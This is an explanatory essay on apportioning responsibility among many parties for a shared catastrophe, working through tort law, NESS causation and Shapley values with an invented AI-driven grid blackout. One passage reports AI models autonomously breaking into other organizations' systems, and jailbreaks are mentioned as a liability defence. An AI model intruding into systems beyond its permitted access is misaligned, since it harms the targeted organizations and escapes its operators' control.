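# Dividing responsibility for a catastrophe that many parties caused together

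## What makes responsibility for a shared catastrophe hard to divide?

When several people or organizations cause a disaster together, courts and moral philosophers must decide who is responsible and how much. Judges have faced this problem in lawsuits over pollution and dangerous drugs, and general-purpose AI adds a new version of it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe responsibility for AI harms as distributed across model developers, application builders, deployers (the organizations that put a system to work) and users. They consider it uncertain whether existing liability rules are adequate for harms with so many contributors.

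An invented case shows the difficulty. A utility, Dale Power, runs a regional electricity grid with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Some of the agents run on a model from the developer Alder, others on a model from its competitor Birch. Alder had cut its safety testing from eight weeks to two because a third developer, Cedar, was about to release first. Birch tested carefully. Flint, a chip maker, sold all three developers their processors. To save money, Dale had stopped requiring an engineer to approve large changes. One January night, Alder's agents misread a faulty sensor and disconnected a substation. Birch's agents reacted to the sudden drop in a way nobody had seen in testing, and the grid went down for nine days. Four hundred people died. Either company's agents alone would have caused only a flicker in the lights, and an engineer reviewing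 large changes would have stopped the first disconnection.

### Four questions in one

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things here, with different answers: who caused the blackout, who is to blame, who must pay, and who must repair the damage and prevent the next blackout. Alder, Birch and Dale caused it, and perhaps Flint and Cedar did too, since there would have been no models without the chips and the test would have been longer without Cedar's release date. Alder and Dale are presumably to blame, and Birch hardly at all. Who must pay depends on the law, and some legal rules would make Birch pay however careful it was. Only Dale can restore the power, and only Alder and Birch can change their models, so Birch must help prevent the next blackout even though it is hardly to blame for this one.

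The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished senses of "responsibility" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* quotes. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job, and responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking led to it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) apply Hart's scheme to AI and work out which kinds of responsibility depend on which others. On their account, moral responsibility and legal liability both require having caused the harm, but causing it is not enough for either. Blame also requires that the actor could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care people expect of one another. Birch meets the causal condition but probably not the last two.

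Who must pay for a harm does not depend only on who caused it. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that someone can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The usual example is an employer who pays for an employee's carelessness. Duties to repair depend even less on who caused the harm. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which concerns civilian harm from military teams of humans and AI, repeats a plain version of the question: whose duty was it, or is it, to do something about this? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction between retrospective responsibility, where people judge and punish what someone did, and prospective responsibility, such as the duties that come with a role.

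Treating these questions as one can put all the responsibility on the person closest to the harm. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, but investigators also documented engineering failures. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, so only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, was held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues use the case to illustrate a "liability sink", a person who absorbs liability that others share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports a similar tendency in experiments with mock jurors, where blame shifted from a generative AI system to the person using it. Mock juries are an imperfect guide to real ones, but the result is consistent with the Uber case. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, as Porter and colleagues point out, so liability has to fall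 on people and institutions rather than on the AI system itself.

### The vocabulary of a lawsuit

Most of the law on paying for harm is tort law. A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim, rather than the state, can sue the wrongdoer, usually for damages, which are money paid to the victim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, the victim must show that each element of the claim is more probable than not. This standard is much easier to meet than proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it becomes a serious obstacle when there are several possible culprits.

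Under fault liability, the defendant pays only if they were careless. Negligence, the main form, requires four things: the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the duty covers that kind of harm. Courts measure care by what a reasonable person would have done, not by how hard the defendant tried. In the leading English case, a farmer tried to stop his hayrick from catching fire, made things worse, and burned down his neighbour's cottages. The court held him liable even though it accepted that he had done his best.

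Under strict liability, a party must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. An older version of the same entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003), contrasts a driver, who must pay only for injuries caused by careless driving, with someone who blasts with dynamite and must pay for any injury the blasting causes. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) presents strict liability as a workaround for complicated technology, where causation or foreseeability is hard to establish, but it helps less with causation than that suggests. The blaster's victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to prove that the blasting caused the injury, and proving causation is the difficult part for the families in Dale Power's region.

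Lawmakers have not settled which basis should govern AI. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt Directive 2024/2853, under which a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded new liability rules in October 2026, while centre-right members wanted less regulation. In the United States, senators of both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

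Even a clear rule on who is liable doesn't settle each party's share of the responsibility. American courts can already apportion damages by each party's relative contribution to the harm, across negligence, strict liability and intentional wrongs, as *Operational Agency* (2026) notes. But they need a way to measure each contribution. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) lists "who contributed how much" among the open gaps in AI accountability, along with what each party should have to show. The difficulty of measuring contributions depends on how they combined.

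### Five causal patterns

The easiest pattern to divide is *additive harm*, in which each contributor adds a measurable part. If three farms wash 50, 30 and 20 kilograms of fertilizer into a lake, and the clean-up costs $10 a kilogram, the $1,000 bill splits into $500, $300 and $200.

*Threshold harm* occurs only when the combined contributions pass some level. Suppose a village well stays safe up to 100 units of solvent, and three workshops each pour in 40. The total is 120 and the well is ruined. If any one workshop had held back, the total would have been 80 and the water drinkable. Each workshop therefore passes the but-for test, the ordinary legal test of causation, under which conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it.

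If a fourth workshop also pours in 40 units, the total is 160, and taking away any one workshop leaves 120, which is still too much. This is *overdetermined harm*, where there are more contributions than the harm requires, so removing any single one would not prevent it. Under the but-for test, all three original workshops were causes, but once the fourth is added, none of the four is. Few people accept that result. Porter and colleagues suggest using the broader NESS test, under which conduct is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the harm.

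With an *unidentified source*, no one knows which party caused the harm. Suppose four bakeries deliver identical, unmarked loaves to a hospital, and all four have carelessly kept using cracked glass trays. A patient bites on a splinter of glass that came from one of the bakeries, but the loaf is gone and can't be traced. If the bakeries deliver equal numbers of loaves, each has a 25 percent chance of being the source. That is well short of the "more probable than not" standard, so the patient's claim against each bakery fails.

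The last pattern is *shared risk*, in which each party raises the probability of one event. For example, three companies pump waste water into the rock beside the same geological fault. Without them, the chance of a damaging earthquake would be 1 percent a year. Each company adds one percentage point, which brings the chance to 4 percent. If an earthquake then happens, it might have happened anyway. It also may not have come from any one company, because the pressure from all three wells mixed in the same rock, whereas the splinter came from one bakery even if nobody can find out which. Shared risk exists before anyone gets hurt, so it makes sense to ask about a company's share of it even in a year when nothing happens.

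Real disasters combine these patterns. In the blackout, Alder, Birch and Dale were each necessary, like the three workshops. Cedar's part looks more like shared risk, because the pace it set made a careless release by someone more likely.

### Three routes to an AI catastrophe

Misuse of one identifiable model, such as a group using it to help make a biological weapon, resembles threshold harm with two necessary contributions: the model's help and the group's deliberate act. The developer's natural defence is that the group's act cancels the model's contribution. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects developers to argue that a user who jailbreaks a model, or tricks it past its safeguards, breaks the chain of causation. The paper would allow that defence only against sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise developers could avoid liability even when their safeguards were weak. *Where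 Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* divides responsibility more gradually: a customer who removes the safeguards takes on liability, and the developer's liability decreases.

If the group had got the same sufficient instructions from three different models, the developers' contributions would be overdetermined. Bengio and colleagues say misuse is harder to trace when a model's weights are openly downloadable, so if the group had used such a model, investigators might be unable to identify the source.

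An accident across several companies' systems can be a threshold harm, like the blackout, or an overdetermined harm. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper on large networks of AI agents, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that harmful collective behaviour may not be predictable from the properties of each agent, and that there may be no single agent fully responsible for the outcome. They call this a "problem of many hands". Harm can be overdetermined when several systems share a flaw. Bengio and colleagues observe that a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it, and that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities. If three companies' agents have the same flaw and any one of them would have brought the grid down, each company can say that its own agent made no difference.

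Accountability is unsettled even when the developer is known, and it would be harder to settle if more companies were involved. During 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawsuits were possible, but that some legal experts expected criminal investigations to face an extremely high burden, partly because there was no evidence that anyone had designed the models to do this.

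A race that makes every developer less careful creates mostly shared risk. A developer that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals, and according to Bengio and colleagues, governments competing with other countries face a similar trade-off. Each developer then raises the chance of a catastrophe both through its own models and through the pressure it puts on the others. Some companies state the risk they will tolerate as marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. When many developers are releasing models, that amount can be small for each new model while the total risk keeps rising. A race could also end in threshold harm if many small losses of human control accumulated until institutions stopped working, though there is little evidence for such tipping points.

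### Two demands that pull apart

People want the shares in any division of responsibility to add up to the whole, so that the victims are paid in full, once, and no defendant pays for harm that others have already covered. They also want nobody to escape responsibility because others took part. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), when courts have no method for dividing fault, either victims go unpaid or developers face liability so unpredictable that it discourages innovation or leads them to look for a friendlier jurisdiction.

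Both demands are easy to meet for the farms and the lake, but not for the well. Suppose a new well costs $120,000. If each workshop owes whatever loss would have been avoided without it, three workshops owe $120,000 each, or $360,000 in all, while four owe nothing, because any three would have ruined the well without the fourth. Equal shares add up to $120,000, but each share is $40,000 with three workshops and $30,000 with four, so every workshop's bill falls by a quarter because another workshop did the same wrong. The Shapley value averages the harm a party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined in. This and other more refined methods also produce shares that add up, but they too charge four identical workshops $30,000 each.

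Dividing the damages affects safety as well as fairness, because a party that expects a smaller bill has less reason to prevent the harm. The older Stanford entry describes one party that is strictly liable for a $100 injury and will spend $90 to prevent it. Suppose instead that the injury happens only if two companies are both careless, and that either could prevent it for $90. If each expects to pay half the damages, neither will spend $90 to avoid a $50 bill, so the $100 injury happens. For each company to have a reason of its own to act, each must expect a bill above $90, and the two bills would then total more than $180 for a $100 loss.

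The conflict over money is arithmetic because a loss is a fixed sum, so more payers means each pays less. It is much less clear that blame is a fixed sum. The fact that Dale was also careless does not obviously make Alder less to blame for the four hundred deaths.

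## Who counts as a cause when no single contribution was decisive?

Courts normally begin with the but-for test. As Robertson (2009) explains in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a court in a negligence case identifies the injury and the careless conduct, imagines the conduct corrected just enough to make it careful, changes nothing else, and asks whether the victim would probably have escaped the injury. If a speeding driver could not have stopped in time even at a safe speed, the speeding was not a cause. A manufacturer that left a warning off its product usually wins if the injured user admits he would never have read one. The test also matches ordinary speech, since someone who drops a shoe and asks "Did I wake you?" wants to know whether you would otherwise have stayed asleep.

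### Two fires and twenty-six mills

The but-for test goes wrong when a harm is overdetermined, as with the four workshops and the well. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, a 1927 Wisconsin case, two fires merged and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither was a cause under the test.

The problem is harder when every contribution is small. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, decided in New York in 1904, twenty-six mill owners discharged sewage into a creek above the plaintiff's land, and the stench made the property useless. The court called each discharge "merely nominal". No mill could have done the damage alone, and apparently none would have made a noticeable difference by stopping. Each discharge therefore fails the but-for test. It also fails the simplest alternative test for the two fires, which counts a contribution as a cause if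 it would have been enough by itself. Greenhouse gas emitters can make the same argument as the mills, as the energy company RWE did when a Peruvian farmer sued it.

The New York court held the mill owners liable anyway. It inferred that they had acted together, since each knew what the others were doing. Robertson treats this as one of several exceptions that let courts keep the but-for test for everything else. But the mill owners had no agreement, so the court had to assume one. The court explained their liability better when it said, "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it."

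Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, reject two further repairs. Some lawyers describe the injury in more detail, as the destruction of the house *by two fires*, so that each fire becomes necessary for that exact event. But with enough detail, anything becomes a cause. If the description of a death includes the victim's hat, the hat counts as a cause of the death. Other lawyers imagine removing all the competing contributions at once. Without either fire the house would have stood, so they count both fires as causes. But an irrelevant condition grouped with the two fires would also pass this test.

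### The NESS test

The alternative goes back to John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1843 that a whole set of conditions produces an event. A spark starts a fire only with fuel and oxygen. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré applied this idea to particular events, and called a condition causally relevant if it was needed to complete a set of conditions that were jointly sufficient. They apparently assumed that such a condition was also either a but-for cause or sufficient by itself, so their test didn't cover the mills. The German legal scholar Ingeborg Puppe independently developed a similar test in 1980. In 1985 the American tort scholar Richard Wright revived Hart and Honoré's version, dropped their restrictions and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set".

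Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, words the test more carefully than before, to meet objections from philosophers. A condition contributed to a result if, and only if, there is some set of conditions for which all of the following hold:

1. Every condition in the set actually existed on that occasion.
2. The set was sufficient for the result.
3. Without the condition in question, the set would not have been sufficient.

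A contribution is a cause if it is necessary to at least one set of conditions that is sufficient for the harm. Suppose two fires reach a house and either would have destroyed it. The first fire, the oxygen, the dry fuel and the house form a sufficient set, which would not be sufficient without that fire. The same reasoning makes the second fire a cause. Now suppose twenty-six mills discharge into a creek, and twenty discharges are enough to ruin it but nineteen are not. Each mill is necessary to a set made up of itself and nineteen others, so all twenty-six are causes. The remaining six can be left out of that set even though they also discharged, because they made the pollution worse and did not keep the other mills from polluting the creek.

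The third requirement excludes irrelevant conditions. If the woman who started a fire wore a pink ribbon, one can add the ribbon to a set of conditions sufficient for the fire, but the set is still sufficient without it.

Wright and Puppe disagree about unequal contributions. Suppose a motion needs 200 votes, and one shareholder casts 200 in favour and another casts 100. The large shareholder is a cause. Wright counts the small one too, because the large shareholder did cast "at least 100" votes, and 100 votes would reach the required 200 only with the small shareholder's 100. Puppe rejects counting only part of a real contribution, so on her view the small shareholder was not a cause. The same disagreement would arise if one AI model gave an attacker all the help needed and a second model repeated half of it.

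### One party needed, two interchangeable

A case with three parties shows where the tests differ. Harm occurs if A acts and at least one of B and C acts, and in fact all three act. Dale Power's blackout would fit this case if either developer's agents could bring down the grid by themselves, as long as no engineer reviewed their decisions. A would be Dale, which dropped the review, and B and C would be the developers, Alder and Birch.

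Only A passes the but-for test, which counts a party as a cause if removing that party alone would prevent the harm. Without B, the harm still happens through A and C, and without C, it still happens through A and B.

Under the NESS test, a contribution counts as a cause if it is necessary to at least one set of contributions sufficient for the outcome. A and B are sufficient together but not alone, so each is necessary to the set {A, B}. Likewise, A and C are each necessary to {A, C}. B therefore counts as a cause even though it is not necessary to the full set {A, B, C}, where A and C would suffice without it.

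| Party | What happens if only this party does not act | But-for cause? | Sets in which it is necessary | NESS cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No harm | Yes | {A, B} and {A, C} | Yes |
| B | Harm, through A and C | No | {A, B} | Yes |
| C | Harm, through A and B | No | {A, C} | Yes |

The NESS answer is more plausible. Under the but-for test, Alder is not a cause because Birch's agents were also on the grid, but it would have been one if Birch had never sold to Dale. Alder's conduct and what its agents did to the substation are the same in both cases.

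### "Substantial factor" and "material contribution"

When the but-for test fails, courts often turn to vaguer phrases. American courts ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand 2019) traces the phrase to the legal scholar Jeremiah Smith, who proposed it shortly before the First World War for a different question, how far along a chain of consequences liability should extend. Courts later applied it to merging fires, and Massachusetts courts now use it in all sorts of cases with several causes. Stapleton's *Factual Causation* found that American judges used it as a synonym for the but-for test, to hide that test's failures, and to disguise special rules that help plaintiffs who lack evidence. Wright and Puppe object that "factor" only restates the question of causation, while "substantial" adds a judgment of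 importance that belongs to the later question of responsibility.

The English legal term is "material contribution", and the leading case is *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). John Wardlaw, a steel dresser, developed a lung disease from breathing silica dust at work. Some of the dust was in the air because his employer had failed to maintain extraction equipment, but most of it probably did not result from any breach of duty. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust from its breach had materially contributed to the disease.

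Many lawyers read the Wardlaw decision as an exception to the but-for test. Bailey (2018), in *‘Material contribution’ after Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board*, argues that it was not. Wardlaw's disease came from dust building up in his lungs, and he would not have fallen ill when he did without the dust his employer was at fault for. On that reading, which fits the medical evidence, his illness was a threshold harm and the employer was an ordinary but-for cause. Bailey accepts that English law already makes an exception where several wrongful causes were each sufficient. But he wants judges to justify any new exception openly instead of relying on the phrase "material contribution", which has at least three other meanings.

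The American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" of the law influence American courts, tried to clarify the vocabulary in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. The Restatement dropped "substantial factor" and, as Stapleton had urged, put factual causation and the scope of liability in separate chapters. Section 26 adopts the but-for test. Section 27 deals with multiple sufficient causes, counting each of several acts as a cause if each would have been a but-for cause in the absence of the others. Read literally, this covers the two fires but not the mills, because one mill alone would have harmed nobody. The official comments extend the rule to the mills by also counting conduct that was insufficient alone but necessary to a sufficient set, which is the NESS test. Under section 36, a party whose contribution was trivial beside the others' generally escapes liability, though it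 may still have been a cause.

Weigand thinks the comments go too far because they allow liability for conduct that was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm, and sees no justification for shifting a loss to someone who made no difference. But all twenty-six mill owners can make this argument, and if it succeeds for all of them, the landowner bears a loss that only they produced. The argument is better understood as one about who should pay, which courts can decide under section 36 and the rules on damages without denying that the sewage polluted the creek.

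American courts remain divided. The Supreme Court decided two relevant cases in 2014. In *Burrage v. United States*, it required but-for causation. In *Paroline v. United States*, it held that a man who possessed images of a child's abuse was a cause of her suffering at knowing how many people had them, although she would have suffered almost as much with one fewer possessor. Wright and Puppe read *Paroline* as relying on the idea behind the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test. Wright's *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021) reports that academics generally accept the test, as do a growing number of the courts that learn of it. Wright is the test's main advocate, but its critics also call it the most influential work in the field.

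### Late fires, fallen bridges and Bill Gates

Philosophers call it preemption when one sufficient cause prevents another from taking effect. Suppose the first fire burns the house down an hour before the second arrives. The second fire would have been sufficient to destroy the house, but it burned nothing. Wright replies that a cause is "sufficient" only if every step of the causal process actually took place. To destroy a house, a fire must reach it while it is still standing, and the second fire did not.

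In an example from Fumerton and Kress's *Causation and the Law* (2001), a collapsed bridge blocks a ship's way upriver to port, and a second bridge has collapsed further on. Wright says that only the first bridge caused the delay, because the ship never reached the second. Fumerton and Kress answer that the second bridge blocks the only channel and the ship is below it, and that by the laws of nature these facts already guarantee the ship won't arrive. The second bridge therefore seems to belong to a set of conditions sufficient for the delay after all.

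A falling barometer may reliably precede a storm without causing it. To exclude such cases, Wright requires a set of conditions to be *causally* sufficient, not just to guarantee the effect. This means that the set must complete a causal law running from causes to effect. Fumerton and Kress reply that this is circular, because the test then explains causation by means of causal laws.

Wright answers that people learn causal laws from observation and experiment, for instance by changing one condition while holding the others fixed. This is incomplete as philosophy because it doesn't explain what makes a law causal, but it is usually good enough for a court. Engineers can testify about how an agent's command disconnects a substation, and the court can then use the NESS test to decide which parties count as causes. Fumerton and Kress themselves accept that an account could be valuable even if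 it leaves causal sufficiency unexplained.

They also point out that the test admits a great many causes. Suppose a railway switchman fails to pull a switch and two trains collide. One of the conditions that were together sufficient for the collision was that nobody else was supervising the switchman, so Bill Gates's failure to supervise him was also a NESS cause. In the blackout, Flint's chips certainly pass the test. Wright accepts this, because causation is only one of the things a victim must prove. Courts consider only the wrongful conduct among the causes, and then limit how far liability extends. Gates had no duty to watch the switchman, and Flint, as far as anyone knows, did nothing wrong by selling chips. Fumerton and Kress largely agree with this reply. In an AI catastrophe, then, the causal test might exclude very few companies in the supply chain, and the main dispute would be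 about who acted wrongly.

Chance is a more awkward problem. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb triggered by radioactive decay. It explodes after five minutes but could have lain harmless for centuries. Planting the bomb was obviously a cause of the explosion, but it was not part of a sufficient set, because nothing beforehand guaranteed that the bomb would explode. Puppe would count a condition in such a process as a cause if it raised the objective probability of the result. Wright rejects this because it would make anyone who merely increased a risk a cause of the harm.

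That disagreement matters for Cedar, whose planned release made carelessness at Alder more likely. But Wright has another way to count Cedar as a cause, because he holds that information contributed to a decision if the decision-maker considered it and counted it in favour of that decision. Alder's managers shortened the testing because of Cedar's release date, so by his test the date was a cause of their decision, even if saving money would have been reason enough.

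### A definition from computer science

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for question but allowed it to be asked under altered circumstances. Their definition of a cause starts from a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, such as "Harm = A and (B or C)".

In their 2005 version, B is a cause if the harm depends on B once certain other variables are held fixed, possibly at values they did not actually have. Extra conditions ensure that the harm still follows from what B actually did. If C is held fixed at "does not act", the harm happens if B acts and not otherwise, so B is a cause. The same reasoning makes C a cause. The harm depends on A without holding anything fixed, so A is a cause too. These are the same three causes as under NESS.

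Halpern's revised version of 2015 allows variables to be fixed only at their real values. Since C acted, it can be fixed only as acting, so removing B changes nothing and B alone is not a cause. Removing both B and C prevents the harm, so the pair is a cause and each of them is part of it. A is a cause on its own, and the NESS test does not distinguish between A's role and that of B or C.

This approach can also handle the late fire. The model includes a variable for whether the second fire reached a standing house, held at its actual value, "no". Without the first fire, the house then survives, so the first fire was a cause. But people can model the same event differently and get different answers. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) notes that Pearl discussed the NESS idea and then moved on to more technical notions. The paper returns to NESS, defines sufficiency within causal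 models, combines it with two readings of necessity, and arrives at twelve distinct definitions of causation. Each is precise, but a court would still have to choose one.

### Causes without shares

The NESS test identifies the causes of a harm but doesn't divide responsibility among them. Wright and the Third Restatement don't regard this as a defect, because they deny that causation has degrees. The Restatement's notes, which Weigand quotes, borrow a Tennessee court's description of causation as "an all-or-nothing proposition". The test leaves no room for degrees because a condition either is necessary to some sufficient set or is not, and every element of a set is equally indispensable. If the spark, the fuel or the oxygen is missing, for example, there is no fire. Mill thought that people who single out one condition as *the* cause are expressing what interests them, and that science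 gives no basis for the choice. Wright similarly holds that calling Dale "more of a cause" than Alder is a judgment about responsibility expressed in causal language.

The three-party case makes this harder to accept. A belongs to both of the smallest sufficient sets, while B and C belong to one each. A could have prevented the harm alone, but B and C could have prevented it only by both holding back. These differences are facts about how the harm came about, independent of who was careless or who ought to pay, and the NESS test does not capture them.

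## Can each contributor's causal share be calculated?

In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method that can put numbers on these differences. He designed it to divide the gains from cooperation among partners, but the same arithmetic can divide a loss. If the parties join one at a time, each adds some amount of harm when it joins. The method assigns each party the average of that amount over every order in which the parties could have joined, which is called its Shapley value.

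### Six orders and a formula

In the earlier example, the harm occurs if A acts and at least one of B and C acts. Whatever order the three act in, one of them completes the harm.

| Order of joining | Who completes the harm |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. B and C each complete it in one order, so each has a share of 1/6. If the blackout fitted this pattern, with Dale as A and the developers Alder and Birch as B and C, a loss of $600 million would cost Dale $400 million and each developer $100 million.

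The general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of party i, and n is the number of parties. S is any group of the other parties, including the empty group, and s is the number of parties in S. v(S) is the harm that the members of S would have caused if everyone outside S had behaved properly. S ∪ {i} is S with i added, so the second bracket is the harm that i adds to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of the parties in which exactly the members of S come before i. An exclamation mark after a number means multiplying together every whole number from 1 up to it, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1. Σ means adding up the results for every possible S.

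If the whole loss counts as 1, A adds 0 to the empty group, because A alone is harmless. A adds 1 to {B} and 1 to {C}, each with a weight of 1/6, and 1 to {B, C}, with a weight of 1/3. A's share is therefore 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3, as in the table.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, get the same shares from an example in which firms A, B and C pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a salmon pond, where 75 units are lethal. The but-for test considers only a party's *leave-one-out share*, the harm that would be avoided if only that party were removed. This is the entire loss for A and nothing for B or C. A party's *first-in share*, the harm it would have produced alone, is zero for all three. The Shapley value averages the harm a party adds over every order in which the parties could be added, from first to last. If harm is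 all-or-nothing and an extra contributor can never prevent it, a party's Shapley value is above zero exactly when the party is a cause under the NESS test.

### The conditions behind the formula

Many other rules would also divide a loss. Shapley proved that his is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole loss.
- **Symmetry:** two parties that add the same harm to every group pay the same.
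- **Null player:** a party that adds nothing to any group pays nothing. If three people push a parked car off a mountain while a fourth speeds along a distant highway, the fourth is careless too but owes nothing for the car.
- **Additivity:** if a loss has separate parts, dividing each part and adding up the results gives the same bills as dividing the total at once.

Ferey and Dehez defend additivity, the least obvious of the four conditions, with the example of two fish farms on one lake. A and B ruin one farm, and B and C ruin the other. Under an additive rule, B's total bill is the same whether the farms' owners sue together or separately. The economist Peyton Young later showed that a single condition, *strong monotonicity*, can replace the last two. Under this condition, a party's share must not fall if its contribution to every group stays the same or grows.

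A court can reject the formula only by rejecting at least one of these conditions. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined a measure in 2004, the *degree of responsibility*, that does not require efficiency. They count the smallest number of other changes that would have made the outcome depend on a given party, add one, and divide 1 by the result. The harm already depends on A, so A's degree is 1. It would depend on B only if C had not acted, which is one change, so B's degree is 1/2, and so is C's. The three degrees add up to 2. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

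These degrees are a good measure of how close each party came to being decisive, and they can add up to 2 if blame has no fixed total. To serve as shares of a bill, though, they must first be scaled down to add up to 1.

### Successive injuries and cartels

The Shapley value fits existing law best where one injury follows another. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, study cases in which one wrongdoer hurts somebody and later wrongdoers make the injury worse. If three wrongdoers add damage of d₁, d₂ and d₃ in that order, the first pays d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3, the second pays d₂/2 + d₃/3, and the third pays d₃/3. Nobody pays for damage done before they acted, but the first wrongdoer pays part of all the later damage because there would have been nothing to aggravate without the original injury.

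Their main example is *Webb v Barclays Bank*, an English case from 2001. Mrs Webb, who had a leg weakened by polio, worked for the bank and tripped on its badly kept forecourt. A hospital then carelessly advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank paid her £165,953 and claimed part of it back from the hospital trust. The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 of the loss to the fall and £112,008 to the amputation. It left the bank with the full cost of the fall but only 25 percent of the cost of the amputation, about £81,947 in total. The trust bore the other 75 percent because the court thought its mistake was "much more responsible" for that part. The ordinary Shapley value would have split the cost of the amputation equally, leaving the bank with £109,949.

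The court's division is a *weighted* Shapley value, in which the parties divide shared damage according to weights that reflect their fault. The Third Restatement recommends a similar procedure, in which the court first divides the damage by causation as far as it can, then assigns percentages of responsibility for each part that it cannot divide further. Ferey and Dehez show that this procedure produces a weighted Shapley value for successive injuries. But any split of the amputation costs between two parties corresponds to some pair of weights, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the 25 and 75 percent that the judges chose.

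In the same article, Ferey and Dehez propose that a wrongdoer or group of wrongdoers should pay at least the harm it would have done alone and at most the harm it added to what the others did. A division can meet both limits when the injuries are successive, but not when two fires would each have destroyed the house, because each fire-setter would have to pay at least the whole loss and at most nothing. In the case of A, B and C, the only division that meets both limits makes A pay everything, because neither B nor C added anything to what the other two did. A court that charges B and C 1/6 each therefore abandons the upper limit. That is reasonable, because for overdetermined harm the upper limit is just the but-for test again.

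European competition law comes close to requiring a calculation of this kind. Under a 2014 EU directive, a customer whom a cartel has overcharged can make any one member pay the whole loss. That member can then recover money from the others according to their "relative responsibility for the harm caused", a phrase the directive does not define. In *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, Napel and Welter argue for measuring this responsibility with the Shapley value, where v(S) is the overcharge that a cartel of only the firms in S would have achieved.

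Some lawyers have suggested dividing damages by market share, which is much simpler. Napel and Welter show why that misstates responsibility. A single firm cannot be a cartel, so both members of a two-firm cartel are indispensable and each owes half, even if one sells nine times as much as the other. In larger cartels, a firm's responsibility depends on how much its participation raised the price that a particular customer paid. In one of their examples, two of three firms compete closely with each other and only weakly with the third. Each of the two is responsible for about 35 percent of the overcharge on the third firm's own product, and the third firm for only 30 percent, because ending the rivalry between the close competitors did most to raise all three firms' prices.

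Napel and Welter also simulated cartels of four firms in six kinds of market, and compared the Shapley shares with divisions by sales, revenue, profit and head count. None of these simpler methods reliably approximated the Shapley shares. Division by the profits made during the cartel, for example, did badly in five of the markets but came closest in the sixth.

### Would the shares make anyone more careful?

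*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) studies how rules of causation affect behaviour before any harm occurs. Suppose two firms can each pollute a river. If one does, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Each fish is worth $1, and either firm can avoid polluting for $49. If both pollute, each owes only $30 under the but-for test, because 70 fish would have died without its pollution. A firm that expects the other to pollute will therefore pollute too, since $30 is less than $49. Under the Shapley value, each owes the average of $30 and $70, which is $50, so avoiding pollution is $1 cheaper.

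Lando and Schweizer prove more generally that if careful parties pay nothing and the careless ones together pay for the whole loss, the parties cannot get stuck with everyone being careless because everyone else is. The NESS test also meets this condition, but they prefer the Shapley value, partly because it accounts for harm that one wrong prevents. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, and a nurse forgets to give it. The patient survives but gets worse for lack of treatment. Under the NESS test, the nurse is liable for the decline and the doctor for nothing, whereas the Shapley value puts the whole loss on the doctor.

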